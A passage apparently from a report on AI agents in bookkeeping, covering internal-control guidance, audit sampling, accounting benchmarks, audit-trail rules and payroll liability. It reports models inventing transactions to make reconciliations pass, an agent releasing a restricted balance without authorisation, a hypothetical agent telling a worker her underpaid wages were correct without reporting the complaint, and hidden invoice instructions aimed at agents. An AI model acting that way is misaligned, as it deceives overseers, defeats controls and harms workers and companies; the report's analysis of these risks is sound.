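Human approval can also lose its value. A supervisor who approves 600 agent-prepared entries in an hour spends six seconds on each, which is too little time to check an invoice. COSO considers management to be relying on an AI system when the system's output forms part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. If an agent matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves them using only the agent's output, management is still relying on the agent. If the manager repeats the match on all or a sample of the items and documents the result, management is not relying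 on the agent.

In the first case, COSO expects the company to keep evidence of the prompt, configuration and model version, and of how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. Officers should also describe the review honestly, because Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers to mislead the company's auditor on material points. Telling the auditor that staff "review every entry" could break that rule if staff only click through a list.

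### What COSO recommends

The SEC requires management to assess controls against a recognised framework, and most US companies use the one COSO published in 2013. COSO's 2026 guidance applies that framework's five components and 17 principles to eight kinds of AI use, from reading documents to running whole workflows. The guidance is not legally binding. The accounting firm KPMG, in *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), describes it as applicable to all entities, so a private distributor can use it too.

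For entries that an agent posts by itself, COSO gives the example of a reconciliation agent with four safeguards:

- The agent posts only if its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies.
- Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it.
- Several people must approve any change to the threshold.
- Staff sample the agent's work after each change.

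A model can assign high confidence to a wrong match, so before the company relies on a confidence threshold, it has to validate it by comparing the agent's past confidence scores with the correct answers.

Another of COSO's examples shows an error that such a threshold might miss. An accounting team used generative AI and past invoices to estimate expenses the company owed but had not yet been billed for. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. There was no document for it to misread. Staff noticed at month-end because they compared spending with what they expected, a check that did not depend on the system's output. The company had to make an adjustment the following month.

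COSO also suggests that the meaning of a "control failure" may have to change. It expects companies to set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other measures instead of judging an AI system by a single pass or fail. This is realistic, since no model will be right every time, but limiting the number of errors doesn't limit their size. An agent that gets 99.5 percent of entries right can still seriously misstate the accounts if one of the wrong entries is a $40 million lease. A useful tolerance therefore needs a dollar limit and an independent check on every entry above it.

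Many companies fall well short of this standard. Deloitte reports that only 21 percent of organisations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The firm sells advice on the subject, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap.

### Why one test is not enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. Its main standard on internal control, AS 2201, dates from 2007 and treats fully automated controls favourably because they are not subject to human lapses. If a program holds any invoice more than 5 percent above its purchase order, for example, an auditor can test one invoice above the limit and one below it, then rely on the program for the rest of the year. In later years the auditor may rely on the old test, which the standard calls benchmarking. The auditor must first confirm that the program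 has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

This logic assumes that the program treats similar invoices alike and that nobody can change it unnoticed. Both assumptions may be false for an AI agent. Even if its model always gives the same output for the same input, it has no written 5 percent rule to make it treat two similar invoices alike.

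The auditor then has to sample the agent's work as if a person had done it, and small samples are weak evidence. Suppose the agent gets 2 percent of its entries wrong. The chance that any one entry is correct is 0.98, so if errors are independent, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains no errors is:

0.98<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.60

If the agent posts 40,000 entries a year and about 800 of them are wrong, an auditor who tests one entry would find no error 98 percent of the time. An auditor who tests 25 would still find none about 60 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the auditor would need to test 149 entries. If a sample of 25 contains no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 11 percent.

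Auditors already accept samples of about 25 for controls that people perform many times a day, so the weakness is not new. But they usually have other evidence about a human process, such as the reviewer's experience and explanations. An agent's errors are also unlikely to be independent. They may all involve one supplier that redesigned its invoices, or start on the day of a model update. A sample from March is then weak evidence about December, but management must report on its controls as they stand at year-end. The company should retest after every significant update and sample new suppliers and unusual entries separately.

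The PCAOB's recent work has not removed the need to fit agents into these older rules. In 2024 it updated its standards for auditors who use technology to analyse large sets of a client's data, which concerns the auditor's tools more than the client's. Its new standard QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*), governs how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The board updated its agendas for standards, research and rulemaking on 1 October after its first public comment period on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Any new standard would need SEC approval. The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

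### How well agents keep books

The 2 percent in the arithmetic is an assumption, and published tests of whole bookkeeping tasks give much higher failure rates. In 2025 the New York company Penrose published an early test, AccountingBench, which compared models' accounts with those of a certified public accountant, using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* quotes the finding that the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's balances after the first month.

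Accuracy then fell because each month's accounts begin with the previous month's balances, so earlier errors carried forward. Penrose also found that when accounts did not reconcile, models added unrelated transactions or invented new ones to pass the automatic checks. This is a serious problem for internal control because a reconciliation is supposed to reveal errors. An agent that treats a matching total as its goal can produce one without finding out why the figures differed.

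Those models are now more than a year old, and the test covered one company. In July 2026, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues published a broader test for Ramp, a finance software company, and Mercor, which produces data and tests for AI developers. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at month-end. Agents had to find the relevant files among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records, then reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances or calculate accruals. Another model graded each answer against an average of 13.7 criteria and agreed with human experts 97.1 percent of the time.

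The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria. Each model tried each task eight times. The highest share of tasks that any model got fully right at least once was 21.5 percent, and no model got more than 2.6 percent fully right all eight times. This is evidence against testing an agent only once, because one good result is a poor predictor of the next.

Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 failures by the three best models. None involved the use of tools, and reasoning errors made up between 59 and 79 percent of each model's failures. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released a restricted balance of $15,000. A human employee who did that would have breached the first control in section 13(b)(2), which requires transactions to follow management's authorisation.

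In another example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had recorded its client costs correctly. The ledger and the supporting schedule both showed zero, so the model reported that they agreed and needed no adjustment. Both were wrong, because the firm had booked $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset.

The scores probably understate what agents can do in ordinary bookkeeping. The researchers chose worlds in which three earlier models had scored badly, and left out tasks that required asking a person a question. A deployer can use an agent mainly for routine invoices and let it ask for help.

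Scores have also risen quickly. By mid-November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Gemini 4 Argon meeting 71.5 percent of the criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4. These differences are well within the margin of error. The test now has 100 tasks and averages its results differently, so the increase since July is only approximate. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* says the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. In a separate 2026 test of 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, the best model was 77.3 percent accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry, which ran the test, sells accounting software and benefits if buyers distrust general-purpose models.

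These results matter legally because section 13(b)(2) and Rule 13b2-1 both depend on what is reasonable. Public tests show that leading models rarely close the books correctly, so a finance chief who lets an agent do this without independent checks will find it hard to call that prudent. The finance chief would have a much better defence if the company had tested the agent on routine entries from its own books and found very few errors.

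A study of auditing suggests how to divide the work. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a full year of books and tax filings for invented Brazilian companies, planted errors in them and asked different systems to find them. They measured each system by the money its mistakes would cost: the expected fine or tax for a missed error, and 250 reais of professional time for a false alarm. On companies with clean scanned documents, a strong set of fixed rules lost an average of 108 reais, while the best agent lost 5,699. With badly degraded scans, the rules lost 4,937 reais and the best agent lost 5,986.

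In an early round, agents could use a rule-checking program, and a file left in the system by mistake could have told them what kinds of errors to look for. In about 40 percent of attempts, they still used up their allowed steps without reporting any findings. Giving an agent access to a check is evidently not the same as requiring the check.

The study is exploratory, and the researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of error they had planted, which gave the rules an advantage. But when they changed how delivery dates appeared, the rules found none of the 15 errors that depended on those dates, while an agent found all 15. The cheapest system in a later round used an AI model only to transcribe each scanned page and left the checking to fixed rules. It cost less than a combination of rules and an auditing agent for 54 of 60 companies, and never cost more. A company that divides its bookkeeping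 this way would also be easier to audit, because the auditor could test each fixed rule once and use sampling mainly to check how accurately the model reads documents.

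## What audit-trail rules require a record to show

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted an entry. Regulators require audit trails because people can alter an electronic ledger without leaving the erasures or inserted pages that reveal tampering in a paper one. Most of the rules are therefore meant to preserve each record in its original form. They help less when the original was wrong, as with the distributor's $480,000 order, and an examiner wants to know how software produced it.

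The distributor is a private US company that deals in neither securities nor drugs, so it probably falls under none of the five regimes below. An Indian or German subsidiary would have to follow the local rules.

| Regime | What the log must record | Who counts as the actor | How long the firm keeps it | Can the firm switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option (US broker-dealers) | Every change and deletion, the time of each action, and enough to re-create the original | The individual, "if applicable" | Six years for the main ledgers, three for many other records | No, the trail must be complete |
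| FDA Part 11 (US drug and device records) | Date and time of operator entries and of actions that create, change or delete a record | An operator; each signature belongs to one individual | At least as long as the record itself | No express ban, but the trail must be secure and computer-generated |
| India's edit-log rule (companies) | Every transaction, and each change to the books with its date | The rule does not specify | Eight years | No, the software must prevent it |
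| Germany's GoBD (taxpayers' books) | Changes and deletions, so that the original content stays visible | The responsible person, where there is one | Ten years for books, eight for vouchers | No express ban, but nobody may be able to make untraceable changes |
| EU AI Act (high-risk AI systems) | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Unspecified, except for checks on some biometric matches | At least six months | No express ban, but the system must be able to log throughout its life |

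### From frozen copies to edit logs

Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. Before its 2022 amendments, firms that stored records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Many firms ended up keeping a live system for business and a WORM copy for the regulator. The SEC acknowledged in its Federal Register release (2022) that its staff usually accepted records from the live system unless they suspected alteration.

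eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* now lets a firm either keep using WORM or preserve each record with a complete audit trail. Trade associations had wanted a looser duty to maintain "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a firm can produce a changed or deleted record in its original form.

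Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as the production history of a batch of medicine. According to the eCFR, the audit trail for these records must "independently record the date and time of operator entries and actions", and later changes must not obscure earlier information. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provision, but manufacturers must still meet the underlying record rules.

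Since April 2023, any company in India that keeps its books in accounting software may use only software that records an audit trail of every transaction, logs each change to the books with its date, and does not let anyone disable the trail. The company's auditor must report whether the audit trail ran all year for all transactions and whether they found any tampering. Some auditors have reported software that logged changes made in the application but missed changes made directly in the database. An AI agent with a direct database connection could bypass the log in the same way.

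Germany's GoBD are the Federal Ministry of Finance's principles for keeping and storing electronic books. They build on a law against altering an entry in a way that makes its original content impossible to determine. A business may use locked storage, version histories or automatic logs, as long as nobody can overwrite an entry without leaving a trace. It must also document its accounting procedures in writing, clearly enough for an outside expert to follow them within a reasonable time.

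The GoBD also deal with entries that a program generates without a conventional voucher. The business must be able to show four things:

- the program's internal rules for generating entries;
- an authorised process for changing those rules, including version control and testing;
- use of the approved procedure;
- the actual posting of each entry.

These requirements suit a program that charges depreciation on the first of every month. A business with an AI agent can document its instructions, permissions and model version, but it cannot write down a rule that explains why the model recorded $48,000 as $480,000. A German tax inspector might accept documentation of the checks around the agent instead of such a rule. A system that posts entries by fixed rules and uses a model only to read documents would meet the requirements more easily.

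The EU AI Act is the only one of the five written for AI, and its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agent that evaluates job applicants or an individual's creditworthiness can be high-risk. Bookkeeping and supplier payments are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

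Those duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain all three articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

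### The "who" field

The SEC first proposed that every audit trail identify the individual behind each action. National Regulatory Services, a compliance firm, replied that many systems record a unique identifier instead of a name, and that the actor is often an automated process. According to the Federal Register release, the SEC changed the rule in response. The trail must now give the date and time of both human and automated actions, but it has to identify an individual only "if applicable", and a unique identifier is enough.

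A broker-dealer can therefore comply without naming anyone when its agent posts an entry, and the rule does not expressly require it to identify the agent. The trail must also contain any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, and an examiner could argue that this includes the software's identity. The firm could answer that the SEC was concerned with re-creating altered records, which can be done without knowing which program wrote them.

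Part 11 is much stricter about signatures. Under eCFR's *General requirements*, each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual" and never reused by anyone else, and the organisation must verify that individual's identity before assigning it. Another provision allows only the genuine owner to use a signature that relies on a password. A chemist who gives an agent her password so that it can sign test results breaks these rules even if every result is correct. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the signed record must also show what the signature means, such as approval or authorship, so an agent signing as the chemist would record an approval that she never gave.

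Under FDA rules, a drug's batch record normally identifies the people who performed and checked each significant step. When automated equipment performs the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. The manufacturer doesn't have to name a person as having performed the step, and an inspector can still question the checker.

Most accounting systems have a single user field, and a firm can fill it in one of three ways when an agent has acted.

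A company can let the agent use the accountant's login, as the distributor did. The trail then shows that the accountant created the $480,000 entry, which is false if the agent did. It also becomes weaker evidence of her other work, because nobody can separate her entries from the agent's. She might take the blame for an error she never saw, and a dishonest accountant could make a false entry and blame the agent.

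A *service account*, a login that belongs to a program, avoids the false name. An entry by "AP-SERVICE-01" shows that software acted. But if four agents and an old reordering script share the account, the entry doesn't show which one acted. It also doesn't show who gave the program its task or who could have stopped it. Months later, the only person who knew what the account was for may have left the company.

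The third option is to give each agent its own name and a named human owner, for example "invoice agent 2, owner: accounts payable manager". This is the most informative option, but it can still mislead. Readers may assume that the owner approved the entry when she was only responsible for the agent in general. The agent's name may also stay the same after the vendor replaces the underlying model. And if one manager owns 60 agents, her name on an entry is little evidence that anybody supervised it.

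A firm can avoid most of these problems by recording the software, its owner and any approver in separate fields, and leaving the approver field blank when nobody approved the entry. If an older ledger has only one field, the firm can keep the other details in a linked record. Rule 17a-3, on broker-dealers' order records, provides a precedent. If a firm's order system could not accept the names of everyone who entered or accepted an order, the firm had to produce a separate record identifying them when a regulator requested it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

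### FINRA's advice on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, published its latest annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA treats agents as an emerging risk because they can drift beyond their intended scope, compound hallucinated errors and leave "limited auditability".

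The report suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs of their activity and making clear who has authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. That last restriction would have prevented the distributor's accident, because the agent could have prepared the $480,000 payment but not sent it.

That is more cautious than FINRA's tone at the start of the year. In a January post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, listed agents that execute trades among the types firms were beginning to explore. He warned that multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace, but he did not advise firms to keep agents away from trading.

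FINRA's suggestions are not new rules. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set AI-specific retention requirements. It covered a panel of securities lawyers and compliance executives, who thought existing duties generally applied whether a person or an AI system did the work. For example, FINRA's supervision rule requires a firm to designate a registered principal (a licensed manager) for each type of securities business it conducts, so a human supervisor still has to answer for that part of the business, even though an agent may do much of the work.

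Existing rules apply more clearly to the messages an AI agent sends than to the instructions it receives. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that each type has its own review and retention requirements. Rule 17a-4 also requires firms to keep internal memoranda and communications about their business. An examiner would have the better argument that this includes a prompt that leads to a trade, because "buy 5,000 shares for the Miller account" is the sort of business instruction the rule was meant to preserve, whoever or whatever receives it. A firm could respond that a prompt is a command to a program and not a communication, and the examiner's case would be weaker if an employee had only asked the agent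 to reword a paragraph.

The same rule requires firms to keep powers of attorney and "other evidence of the granting of any discretionary authority" over an account. If a customer agrees in writing that an agent may trade the account within set limits, the firm should treat that agreement as a required record.

According to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*, the previous edition of FINRA's report also encouraged firms to log outputs and track the models they used. It created no new rules but signalled that examinations would look at how firms managed AI. Logging outputs and tracking models goes beyond what Rule 17a-4 expressly requires of an audit trail.

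### The EU's revision of its drug-manufacturing rules

Drug manufacturers in the European Union follow its guide to good manufacturing practice, whose Annex 11 covers computerised systems. Under the version in force, which dates from 2011, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether to keep an audit trail, and should document the reason whenever someone changes or deletes important data. Neither Rule 17a-4 nor Part 11's audit-trail provision requires a reason.

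On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported. The draft Annex 11 would require systems to keep an automatic log of users' manual actions, showing who acted, what changed and when, with a reason for certain changes. The log would have to stay on. An agent that works through an API performs no manual actions, so a manufacturer could read the draft as excluding the agent's changes, which would defeat the purpose of the log. The final text could prevent this by expressly covering automated actions. The SEC confirmed in its 2022 release that its own rule covers such actions.

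The draft Annex 22 avoided much of this problem by restricting the use of AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that, for critical manufacturing uses, the draft ruled out generative AI, large language models, and other models that adapt over time or give probabilistic outputs. For the models it allowed, manufacturers would have to put each tested model under change control and record, during testing, which features of the data contributed to a result.

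Many respondents to the consultation supported the use of generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reconsider the restriction. It scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Reviewers had worked through the comments on Annex 22 by then or soon after, but GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 still needed detailed review. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, found no final version of Annex 22 as of August.

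The two annexes depend on each other. The reference to manual actions in Annex 11 will matter less if the EMA keeps language models out of critical uses, but if the EMA allows them, inspectors will need records of what those models did.

### Are the rules technology-neutral?

FINRA describes its rules as "intended to be technology neutral", and the SEC gave the same aim for its 2022 amendments. The Financial Services Institute, a trade association, told the SEC that the audit-trail option was not neutral because it prescribed specific technical features. That objection was about storage, where the SEC has a good case that its rule is neutral. A firm can meet the rule on its own servers or in the cloud, and the SEC removed the word "computer" from the definition of a recordkeeping system to allow for later inventions.

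Audit-trail rules partly rely on a person having done the work. If a clerk posts a wrong figure, the audit trail identifies her, and an investigator can ask what she was looking at and who told her to pay. The drafters could leave those facts out of the log because someone involved could usually supply them. When an agent does the work, there may be no such person. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is new text, possibly from a newer model, and not a memory of the original decision.

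An audit trail can therefore meet the minimum standard without recording the instruction the agent received, the version of its model, or the documents it read. Rule 17a-4, India's rule and Part 11's audit-trail provision do not expressly require an audit trail to include any of these. The AI Act's general logging provision describes the purposes of the log but does not list its contents. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result.

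Rule 17a-4 (eCFR) requires broker-dealers to be able to produce reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months. If a change to its computer system means an old report can't be reproduced, the firm must provide the parameters it used to generate that report. A comparable rule for agents could require the model version, standing instructions and permissions that applied when the agent posted an entry.

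The main objection is the volume of material, because an agent may read hundreds of pages and produce many drafts for one entry. Some of that material will include salaries, bank details or legal advice that a business should not copy more often than necessary. The SEC faced a smaller version of this problem when it dropped a proposed requirement to re-create "interim iterations" of a record. It explained that the audit trail applies to the final records its rules require, and that a broker-dealer doesn't need one for every intraday update to the data behind its daily record of trades.

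That was sensible for trading data, but an agent's drafts can be the best evidence of how it made a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep full drafts only for large or unusual entries. For every entry the agent posts, the record would still include the instruction, the model version, a list of the documents the agent opened and any approval. Making such logs hard to tamper with is a separate technical problem.

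### What an examiner could learn about the $480,000 entry

Suppose the distributor's ledger met the SEC's audit-trail standard. Its trail for the order might look like this:

| Time | Action | User |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Created inventory entry, $480,000 | Accountant |
| 09:14:09 | Approved entry | Accountant |
| 09:16:31 | Released payment, $480,000 | Accountant |

An examiner could confirm that nobody had changed the entry since 09:14 and that one login had carried out all three steps. She could compare the figure with the supplier's quotation and find the extra $432,000. The seven seconds between creation and approval would suggest that software had carried out the steps, or that the accountant had approved the entry without reading it. The trail alone could not show which, but records from outside the ledger, such as the login's network address or the accountant's calendar, might.

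The trail would not show whether a manager had told the agent to accept the supplier's terms or only to check them, whether the agent had opened the quotation, or whether the vendor had replaced the model the night before. If the agent had drafted the entry at $48,000 and then changed it to the wrong amount before posting, the draft would show when the error occurred, but the SEC's rule would not require the distributor to keep it.

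A separate login for the agent would make clear who acted but leave the other gaps. The agent's own activity log might fill them, if the distributor or its vendor had kept one. The AI Act would not require a log for this use, and even for high-risk systems the minimum retention period is only six months. An Indian company must keep the ledger entry for eight years, so an examiner in the second year could find the entry but no record of how the agent produced it.

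The supporting documents can sometimes help. If the supplier's invoice contained a hidden instruction in white type, the original file would preserve it but a paper printout would not. The GoBD generally require a business to keep an electronic invoice in the format it arrived in, so a German examiner would have a good chance of finding the text. She would still need the agent's log to prove that the agent had read it.

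## Payroll: the employer's duties when an agent runs the pay

The distributor's agent also dropped 1.5 overtime hours a week from the pay of 200 workers for 26 weeks. For the supplier order, a court first had to treat the software's action as the distributor's own. It does not have to do so for unpaid wages, because the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938 puts the duty to pay on the employer. The employer breaches that duty when the money does not arrive, whoever or whatever prepared the pay run. Similarly, an employer can delegate payroll tax work to a clerk, an outside firm or an AI agent, but in nearly every case it still owes the tax.

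### Unpaid overtime

The FLSA requires employers to pay most hourly staff at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours above 40 in a week. The employer must pay for work that it knew about or had reason to know about. This limit can matter when staff work off the clock, but it does not help the distributor, because its own time clock recorded the hours. The distributor must pay for them even though no manager knew the agent was leaving them out.

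If the workers' regular rate is $30 an hour, their overtime rate is $45, and the distributor owes:

1.5 hours × 26 weeks × 200 workers × $45 = $351,000

The $351,000 comes to $1,755 per worker. An employer generally owes the same amount again as "liquidated damages", for a total of $702,000. It must also pay the workers' reasonable legal fees. Courts treat doubling as the norm, according to an appeals opinion that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reproduces. The $351,000 is also taxable pay, so the distributor owes about $26,850 for its own share of Social Security and Medicare tax.

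Correcting the error later does not remove the violation, because overtime is due on the regular payday. When a ransomware attack disabled Kronos, an outside timekeeping system, in 2021, Honda temporarily paid hourly staff for 40 regular hours and three overtime hours a week. It later analysed about three million time-clock swipes and issued about 20,000 statements correcting workers' pay (HR Dive, 2025). One worker received more than $2,000, and was then paid for every additional hour he claimed for the disputed weeks. He still sued over the delay, arguing that Honda had not acted in good faith because it had no backup timekeeping system. A federal judge let the claim proceed in July 2025. Honda agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle, according to *Honda, Employees Settle Wage Claims in Kronos Outage Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2026), so no court decided whether an employer needs a backup.

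### Good faith, with and without checks

A court may reduce or refuse the doubling if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for believing it was obeying the FLSA. Employers sometimes succeed. Fox Rothschild's *Court Refuses to Award Liquidated Damages in FLSA Collective Action* (2019) describes a restaurant that paid sushi chefs and servers a lump sum for 52-hour weeks. The restaurant owed more than $112,000 in back pay, but the court did not double it. The U.S. Court of Appeals (2024) upheld a trial judge's refusal to double the roughly $22.25 million that East Penn owed 11,780 workers for time spent changing and showering.

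Indifference is harder to defend. In *Parks v. Central USA Wireless*, which the Overtime Law Blog discusses, a manager had not asked a lawyer or an outside firm whether the workers qualified for overtime and "didn't think anything else about it". The court held that this amounted to an admission of negligence, which was enough for doubled damages.

The distributor's managers did not know about the missing hours, so they would have to argue that they believed the agent was paying people correctly and had good reason to believe it. If they had only connected the agent and glanced at the payroll total each week, their case would resemble *Parks*, and they should expect to pay the full $702,000.

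Evidence of checks would help, such as tests on old pay runs before launch, regular comparisons of time-clock records with payslips, and notes showing how staff handled complaints. But the agent underpaid every worker every week, and comparing one worker's clock record with one payslip would have exposed the error, so the court will ask why the checks missed it. If staff compared payslips with timesheets that the agent had already reduced, the managers were honest but probably not reasonable. Their defense would be stronger if the agent was deducting 18 minutes a day for shift handovers under a rule that an employment lawyer had reviewed and wrongly approved.

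The court can also double only part of the unpaid wages. Suppose the distributor had reasonable grounds at first, but a worker complained at the end of week eight, and the agent told her that her pay was correct and reported the complaint to no one. The court might double only the wages for the remaining 18 weeks, at $13,500 a week. The distributor would then owe $351,000 in wages and $243,000 in liquidated damages.

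### When the agent's records are wrong

Part 516 of the U.S. Department of Labor's regulations requires every covered employer to keep wage and hour records. The department's *Recordkeeping and Reporting* lists what these must contain, including hours worked each day and week, the regular hourly rate, overtime earnings, deductions, and the date of each payment. Employers must keep payroll records for three years and the time cards used to calculate pay for two. They don't have to record who or what calculated the pay, so a complete set of records may not show that an agent was involved.

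An agent that "cleans" timesheets by overwriting the original clock data creates a bigger problem, because it can destroy the only accurate record of the hours. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co*, decided in 1946, sets out what happens then:

- The workers show that they did work for which the employer did not properly pay them, with enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much.
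- The employer must then prove the precise amount of work, or show that the inference is unreasonable.
- If it can do neither, the court may award an approximate sum.

The Supreme Court added that an employer without proper records cannot complain that the damages are imprecise. If the distributor's agent had overwritten the clock data, and workers credibly testified that they had lost about two hours a week, the wage debt could rise from $351,000 to $468,000, or $936,000 after doubling. Giving an agent read-only access to the clock data would avoid this risk.

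### Payroll tax and outside payroll firms

Each payday, an employer withholds income tax and the workers' share of Social Security and Medicare tax. It adds its own share and deposits the total with the US Treasury. Suppose the distributor must deposit $60,000 for a weekly pay run of $240,000, of which $42,000 comes out of workers' pay and $18,000 is its own share.

If the agent misses the deposit, the distributor still owes the $60,000, plus interest and a penalty. The penalty is 2 percent for a deposit up to five days late and 5 percent for one six to fifteen days late, according to TaxAudit's *Help! My Business Owes Back Payroll Taxes to the IRS*. It then rises to 10 percent, and to 15 percent if the deposit is still unpaid more than ten days after the first notice from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). On $60,000, the penalty would start at $1,200 and could reach $9,000.

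Employers have used outside payroll firms, often called payroll bureaus, for decades. The IRS's *Outsourcing payroll and third-party payers* describes four arrangements, which leave the tax debt in different places:

| Arrangement | Who owes the federal payroll tax |
|---|---|
| Payroll service provider | The employer |
| Reporting agent, authorised on Form 8655 | The employer |
| Agent appointed on Form 2678 | Both the employer and the agent |
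| Certified professional employer organisation | The organisation, in certain situations; otherwise the employer |

A certified professional employer organisation is an IRS-vetted firm that takes over many of an employer's payroll duties. Most businesses instead use an ordinary payroll provider or a reporting agent, and the IRS warns in *Third party payer arrangements* that neither relieves the employer of its tax liability. Reporting agents must remind their clients of this in writing every quarter and recommend that they enrol in the government's electronic payment system, where they can check that deposits have arrived.

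An employer can owe penalties for unpaid payroll taxes even if its payroll provider steals the money. In *Kimdun Inc. v. United States of America* (2016), four companies that ran McDonald's restaurants alleged that their payroll bureau or its bank had embezzled tax money they had sent on time. They sought refunds of about $425,000 in penalties and interest. The law excuses penalties if the employer had "reasonable cause", but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims, ruling that relying on someone else to pay is not reasonable cause.

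It followed a 1993 appeals decision, *Conklin Bros. v. United States*, about a company whose controller missed the deposits. She allegedly intercepted IRS letters and altered records for two years to hide this. An AI agent that sorts the mail and keeps the ledger could also keep missed deposits hidden by mistakenly marking an IRS notice as resolved.

*Conklin* leaves an excuse for a company that was "disabled" from complying. The McDonald's companies relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court excused a company incapacitated by the crimes of its chief executive and chief financial officer, who had both been embezzling. The distributor could hardly make that argument about an agent's mistake, since its managers could have logged in and paid the tax themselves.

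Workers are better protected when withheld tax goes missing than when wages do. After the payroll firm MyPayrollHR collapsed in 2019, Covington's *MyPayrollHR Scandal Serves as Reminder to Verify Employment Tax Deposits* (2019) explained that employees get credit for tax withheld from their pay even if it never reaches the Treasury. The employer may have to pay that tax again.

These cases are a strong precedent for AI agents, because if theft by an outside firm does not excuse an employer, a fault in the employer's own software is unlikely to. The comparison is weaker when the employer tries to recover its loss. The Journal of Accountancy describes a payroll firm whose owner embezzled more than $2 million from over 50 clients. One client, the medical practice Pediatric Affiliates, still owed its payroll tax, but it won a $1.2 million judgment against the firm and its owner. An AI agent cannot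 pay a judgment, sign Form 2678 or post the bond that a certified organisation must provide. The distributor can sue only the companies behind the agent, which may never have handled the tax money.

UK employers report more often because they must send HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) details of each employee's pay and deductions on or before every payday. An agent's error therefore reaches HMRC with the same pay run. The employer remains legally responsible even if it pays someone else to run its payroll, and a late report can cost a company of the distributor's size £300 a month. UK law is more forgiving than *Conklin*, because reliance on another person can excuse a late report if the employer took reasonable care to avoid the failure. The rule about relying on another person does not quite fit an AI agent, but HMRC also accepts some software failures as a reasonable excuse.

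### The manager who did not read the warning

Section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code can make individuals pay the $42,000 that the distributor withheld from its workers, but not the company's own $18,000 share. It applies to a "responsible person" who willfully fails to pay the withheld tax to the IRS. The IRS's *Employment taxes and the Trust Fund Recovery Penalty (TFRP)* defines this as someone with the duty and power to direct payment, which can include an officer, an employee, or a payroll provider and its staff. The definition does not cover the AI agent. A vendor that only supplies software probably has too little control over the money to qualify, but one that collects and forwards the tax could.

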